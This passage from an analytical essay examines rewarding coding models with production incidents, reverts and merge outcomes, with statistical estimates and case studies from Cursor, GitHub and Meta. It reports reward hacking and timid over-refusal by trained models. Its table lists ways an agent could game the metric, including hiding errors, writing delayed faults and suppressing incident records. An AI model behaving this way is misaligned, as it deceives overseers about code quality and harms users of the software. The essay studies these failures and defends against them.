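A short observation window would miss faults like the coffee subscription that charged people twice after 30 days. A 60-day window would catch that fault, but the model may be long out of date by then. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, can release a new version of its own model every five hours. At that pace, it would release 288 versions before a change's outcome was final. The standard training methods need results from the current version because they adjust the probabilities of that version's outputs.

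Blame is harder to divide. If a release of 20 changes fails and nobody can find the cause, dividing the penalty equally would give each change 1 − 5 = −4, including at least some that were harmless. I would accept that unfairness, because leaving unexplained failures out of training could let a model do better by writing changes whose failures are hard to trace. When an agent and a person both worked on a change, the company could use Wang and colleagues' measure of "code survival", the share of lines from one piece of the agent's work that remain in the final merged version. An agent shouldn't be penalised for a change if none of its code remains in that version.

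If unmerged changes earn 0, the model loses nothing by wasting a reviewer's time. A small penalty would discourage that, but it would also discourage difficult work, which reviewers reject more often. In the public projects described earlier, developers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes and 64% of their bug fixes. Before any penalties, a documentation change would therefore earn 0.84 on average and a bug fix 0.64. The model could also earn 4 points for a single task by splitting it into four changes. Rewarding completed tasks instead of merged changes removes the incentive to split them, and letting people choose the tasks reduces the model's ability to favor easy work.

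### A rare penalty is a noisy one

At an incident rate of 0.17% and C = 100, the average penalty is 0.17 points per change. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual results typically are from the average, is:

C × √(p(1 − p)) = 100 × √(0.0017 × 0.9983) ≈ 4.1

That is 24 times the average penalty. Raising C doesn't help, because it increases both numbers by the same factor. A batch of 1,000 merged changes would contain one or two incidents on average, and about 18% of such batches would contain none.

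Weighting incidents by severity makes the reward fairer but noisier. Suppose nine incidents in ten carry a penalty of 50 points and the tenth carries 550. The average penalty per incident is still 100 points, but the standard deviation of the penalty per change rises to 7.4 points, which is 44 times the average penalty per change.

To see how much data this requires, suppose a company wants to know whether a new model version causes more failures than the old one. With a 5% significance level and a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, the number of changes needed from each version is roughly:

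n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Event | Rates to tell apart | Merged changes needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 0.17% and 0.20% | 322,000 |
| Incident | 0.17% and 0.34% | 13,800 |
| Revert | 10% and 11.8% | 4,700 |
| Revert | 10% and 20% | 200 |

Many small training updates can add up to a useful improvement even if the result behind each one isn't statistically significant. This works only if training includes enough failures to distinguish the effect of bad code from chance.

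Training in simulation also allows several attempts at the same problem. Zhu and colleagues' model made four attempts at each one, so the training process could compare failed attempts with successful ones. A company can normally deploy only one version of a change, so if it fails, nobody knows whether another version would have failed too.

Reverts need far less data, as the table shows, because they are much more common, but not all of them are caused by faults. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that some reverts at Meta may be precautionary, and that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident. A manager may also have a working feature reverted because the company's plans changed, and penalising the model for that would teach it nothing about writing safer code. Kraishan adds that searching for reverts by their commit messages misses "silent rewrites", where somebody replaces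 the code without mentioning a revert. More data won't average out these errors if they are more common for some kinds of work than for others.

### A risk score as an immediate reward

A company with a working risk score might well be tempted to use it as reward. The training process could score a hundred attempts at the same task within minutes, without shipping any of them or waiting to see whether they fail.

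However, Abreu and colleagues trained their score on diffs from before AI agents wrote much code. Wang and colleagues found that a scoring model that works on one AI model's code can fail on code from a closely related model. They trained one scoring model, or critic, only on whether code survived, then used it to pick the best of four attempts at a task. Its picks succeeded 7 percentage points more often than random picks for attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 8 points less often for attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. Training the critic to also recognise 24 specific behaviours, such as insufficient testing, made it slightly better than random on both.

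Like gating, a penalty based on the score would fall almost entirely on harmless changes. The flagged changes are riskier than average, so the penalty would somewhat discourage risky changes, but it would mostly discourage ordinary work on important code.

The biggest problem is that the coding model can learn to make its changes look safe. Meta's language model calculates the risk score from a diff's title, test plan and code, and a coding agent may write all three. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 attempts at the expiry check, and five of them number the months wrongly. If a longer test plan halves the score and the month error doesn't affect it, training will reward long test plans. The average score will fall by half, but five attempts in 100 will still reject December cards. Training tries so many variations that it will probably find any weakness in the score.

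Retraining the score on the agent's own changes would help, but that takes many changes. Abreu and colleagues needed 855,282 diffs to collect 1,981 that had caused SEVs. A company can get more from the score by keeping it out of the agent's training and using it to decide which changes people should review.

### Training on live signals so far

Companies have trained coding models on live data from their users, but with signals much more frequent than incidents. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests the next edit as a developer types. ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning, or training with rewards.) The developer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward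 for a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. This threshold depends on the reward of zero for showing nothing. If that reward were −0.1, the threshold would fall to 15%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the same amount of work, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was that they saw fewer bad ones. This helps because bad suggestions are distracting, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

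Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect its data. Each user response also applies to a single suggestion. Incidents provide less data, more slowly, and tracing them to a change takes work.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a similar training loop, which puts a new model into production only if users accept more of its suggestions in an A/B test. (An A/B test gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results.)

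Acceptance rate is an imperfect target even for code suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on Copilot's acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead padded its suggestions with comments. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments and now looks at several metrics, including how many accepted characters developers keep.

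Cursor later applied its method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for developers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests the new version before releasing it. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or report what happened to the code after deployment.

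Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

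Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done and will complain. This is convincing for faults that users notice quickly, since Composer's users typically respond within an hour, but not for a payment page that fails only when a customer's card expires in December. Cursor still uses simulated tasks as well. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, some with tests as the reward, and again ran into unexpected reward hacking.

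Users' complaints can also be unfair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses a language model to label developers' replies to a coding assistant, recording separately whether each reply was negative and whether its criticism was reasonable. If the assistant followed its instructions and the developer rejected the work anyway, the reply counts as negative but unreasonable. A company that trained a model on incidents would likewise need to record whether an incident occurred separately from whether the code change was at fault.

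Nobody appears to have published an account of training a coding model on production incidents, rollbacks or reverts, though some companies may be doing it privately. Wang and colleagues' work on merges and code survival comes closest, but only 6% of the agent's pieces of work had a merge label and 4% had a survival label.

### Which distortions a model could learn

Teams have many ways to lower a failure rate without shipping safer code. A model could learn some of them just by writing code, while others require powers that it may not have:

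| Behaviour that raises the reward | Could the model do it? |
|---|---|
| Splitting a task into trivial changes | Yes, if each merged change earns a point |
| Asking questions or declining, instead of editing risky code | Yes, as Composer did |
| Hiding errors so that no alarm goes off | Yes, if it can edit error handling or monitoring |
| Writing code that fails only after the window closes | Yes, and nobody would have to intend it |
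| Putting new code behind a flag that stays off until the window closes | Partly, because somebody else may decide when to switch it on |
| Tangling a change with other work so that people fix it instead of reverting it | Yes, if only reverts carry a penalty |
| Not declaring an incident, or lowering its severity | Only if it helps to run the incident process |
| Delaying a revert | Only if it decides when to repair a failure |
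| Choosing a lenient reviewer | Only if it can assign reviewers |

Hiding errors is the most worrying of these. Suppose the shop's agent writes code that catches every payment error, logs nothing and shows the customer a polite message. The server returns a success status and no alarm goes off, so the change keeps its +1. In a simulation, the LinkedIn model did something similar when it removed validation code.

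A model doesn't need to be clever to produce faults that appear after the measurement window closes. If a fault takes 90 days to appear and the window is 60 days, the faulty change gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't discourage it. If the faulty code is also quicker to write or easier to get merged, training will favour it.

I expect a model to learn the trivial and timid behaviours first, because it gets a point for every merged change and incidents are rare. The noise that makes it hard to learn safer coding also makes it hard to learn how to hide incidents. But this protection disappears if the company uses a risk score as the reward, because the model gets immediate feedback on every attempt to look safe.

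Agents may also become able to do what the "only if" rows describe. In public projects, they already write most of the fixes for their own faults. If a company also lets an agent monitor production and decide how to respond to alarms, the agent can influence both the failures and the record of them. The simplest precaution is to keep the incident records, the alarms and the attribution decisions outside the trained agent's control.

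### From monitoring to direct reward

Failure data is useful for more than training, and most of the other uses put less pressure on the metric. The table starts with the least pressure:

| Use | What a change in the number does | Most important safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Prompts a person to investigate | Failures listed by severity |
| Comparing model versions | Decides which version people use | Random assignment of tasks |
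| Deciding what a source may ship | Grants or removes permission to skip review | Human review of a random sample |
| Filtering training data | Removes examples before training | Audit of what the filter keeps and removes |
| Direct reward | Adjusts the model at every step | A measure kept out of training |

Monitoring is the safest use of these metrics because a person can check what a number means before acting on it. Existing evidence supports this use, provided the company considers the failure rate alongside the other measures discussed earlier.

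Comparing model versions by incident rate is reasonable when the difference could be large. At 3,000 changes a week, roughly what Meta's runbooks landed, two versions sharing the work would take about nine weeks to collect 13,800 changes each, enough to detect a doubling of the incident rate. Detecting a rise from 0.17% to 0.20% would take over four years. The company can get results faster by counting reverts and verified follow-up fixes, and keep incidents as a check for serious trouble.

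The more versions a company compares, the more likely it is that the best result is due to luck. Suppose 20 versions are equally safe and each makes 13,800 changes. Each should cause about 23 incidents, but the luckiest will probably cause only about 15. If the company picks that version and advertises a one-third reduction in incidents, the reduction is only luck. Testing the version again on new changes would expose this.

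Meta's RADAR already uses production outcomes to decide which runbooks may skip human review. This puts pressure on the people who write the runbooks, but it doesn't retrain the model after each failure. A clean incident record is weak evidence of safety for a runbook with few diffs, so Meta should give more weight to reverts and rejections. It should also keep sending a random share of approved changes to human reviewers to find what the automatic checks miss.

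Filtering training data is the strongest use that has any published support. Wang and colleagues selected 3,673 pieces of work whose code had survived in full, trained a coding model to imitate them, and tested it on 500 standard problems. The model solved 252, up from 233 before this training. A model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples solved 231, so the selection seems to have mattered, but the gain is only 19 problems and could well be due to chance.

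A model trained on changes that passed a filter imitates past work, and nothing rewards it for finding new ways to beat the filter. But it can still inherit the filter's bias. If the code that passes comes mostly from easy tasks, the model will get less practice on difficult ones, so the company should keep a fixed share of each kind of task. Incidents alone make a poor filter because, at Meta's base rate, removing every change that caused one would remove only 17 of every 10,000 examples.

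The published evidence doesn't support using incidents as a direct reward. A company that still wants to try it should make the incident penalty one part of a broader reward, with tests and reviews providing most of the signal. It should weight incidents by severity, even though this adds noise, and limit how far training can go before people inspect the results. The LinkedIn model's worst behaviour appeared only after the researchers had tripled the number of training steps.

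Random audits would catch some faults that don't show up as incidents, and would provide much more data per change. In the public projects described earlier, 4.5% of agents' merged changes had a verified follow-up fix. If that is roughly the share with a fault, 300 randomly chosen changes would contain about 14 faulty ones, though auditors wouldn't find them all. At Meta's base rate, the same 300 changes would have only about a 40% chance of causing at least one incident. The auditors should look specifically for hidden errors, switched-off alarms and unfinished work behind flags.

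At least one measure should stay out of the reward. For the shop, this could be the share of started payments that customers complete, calculated by a system that the agent can't edit. If the agent's reward rises while this share falls, the company should stop training and investigate. It should also avoid using the measure to choose between versions every week, because that would gradually make it another target.

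A production failure can also improve training without being used directly as a reward. After the December fault, the shop could write a test that tries a card for every expiry month and add it to the agent's training tasks. The agent could then attempt the task thousands of times and get each result within minutes, without any customer losing a payment. The shop would need to keep the test hidden until grading, as *LEGO-RL* does with its tests. This approach covers only faults that somebody has found and understood.
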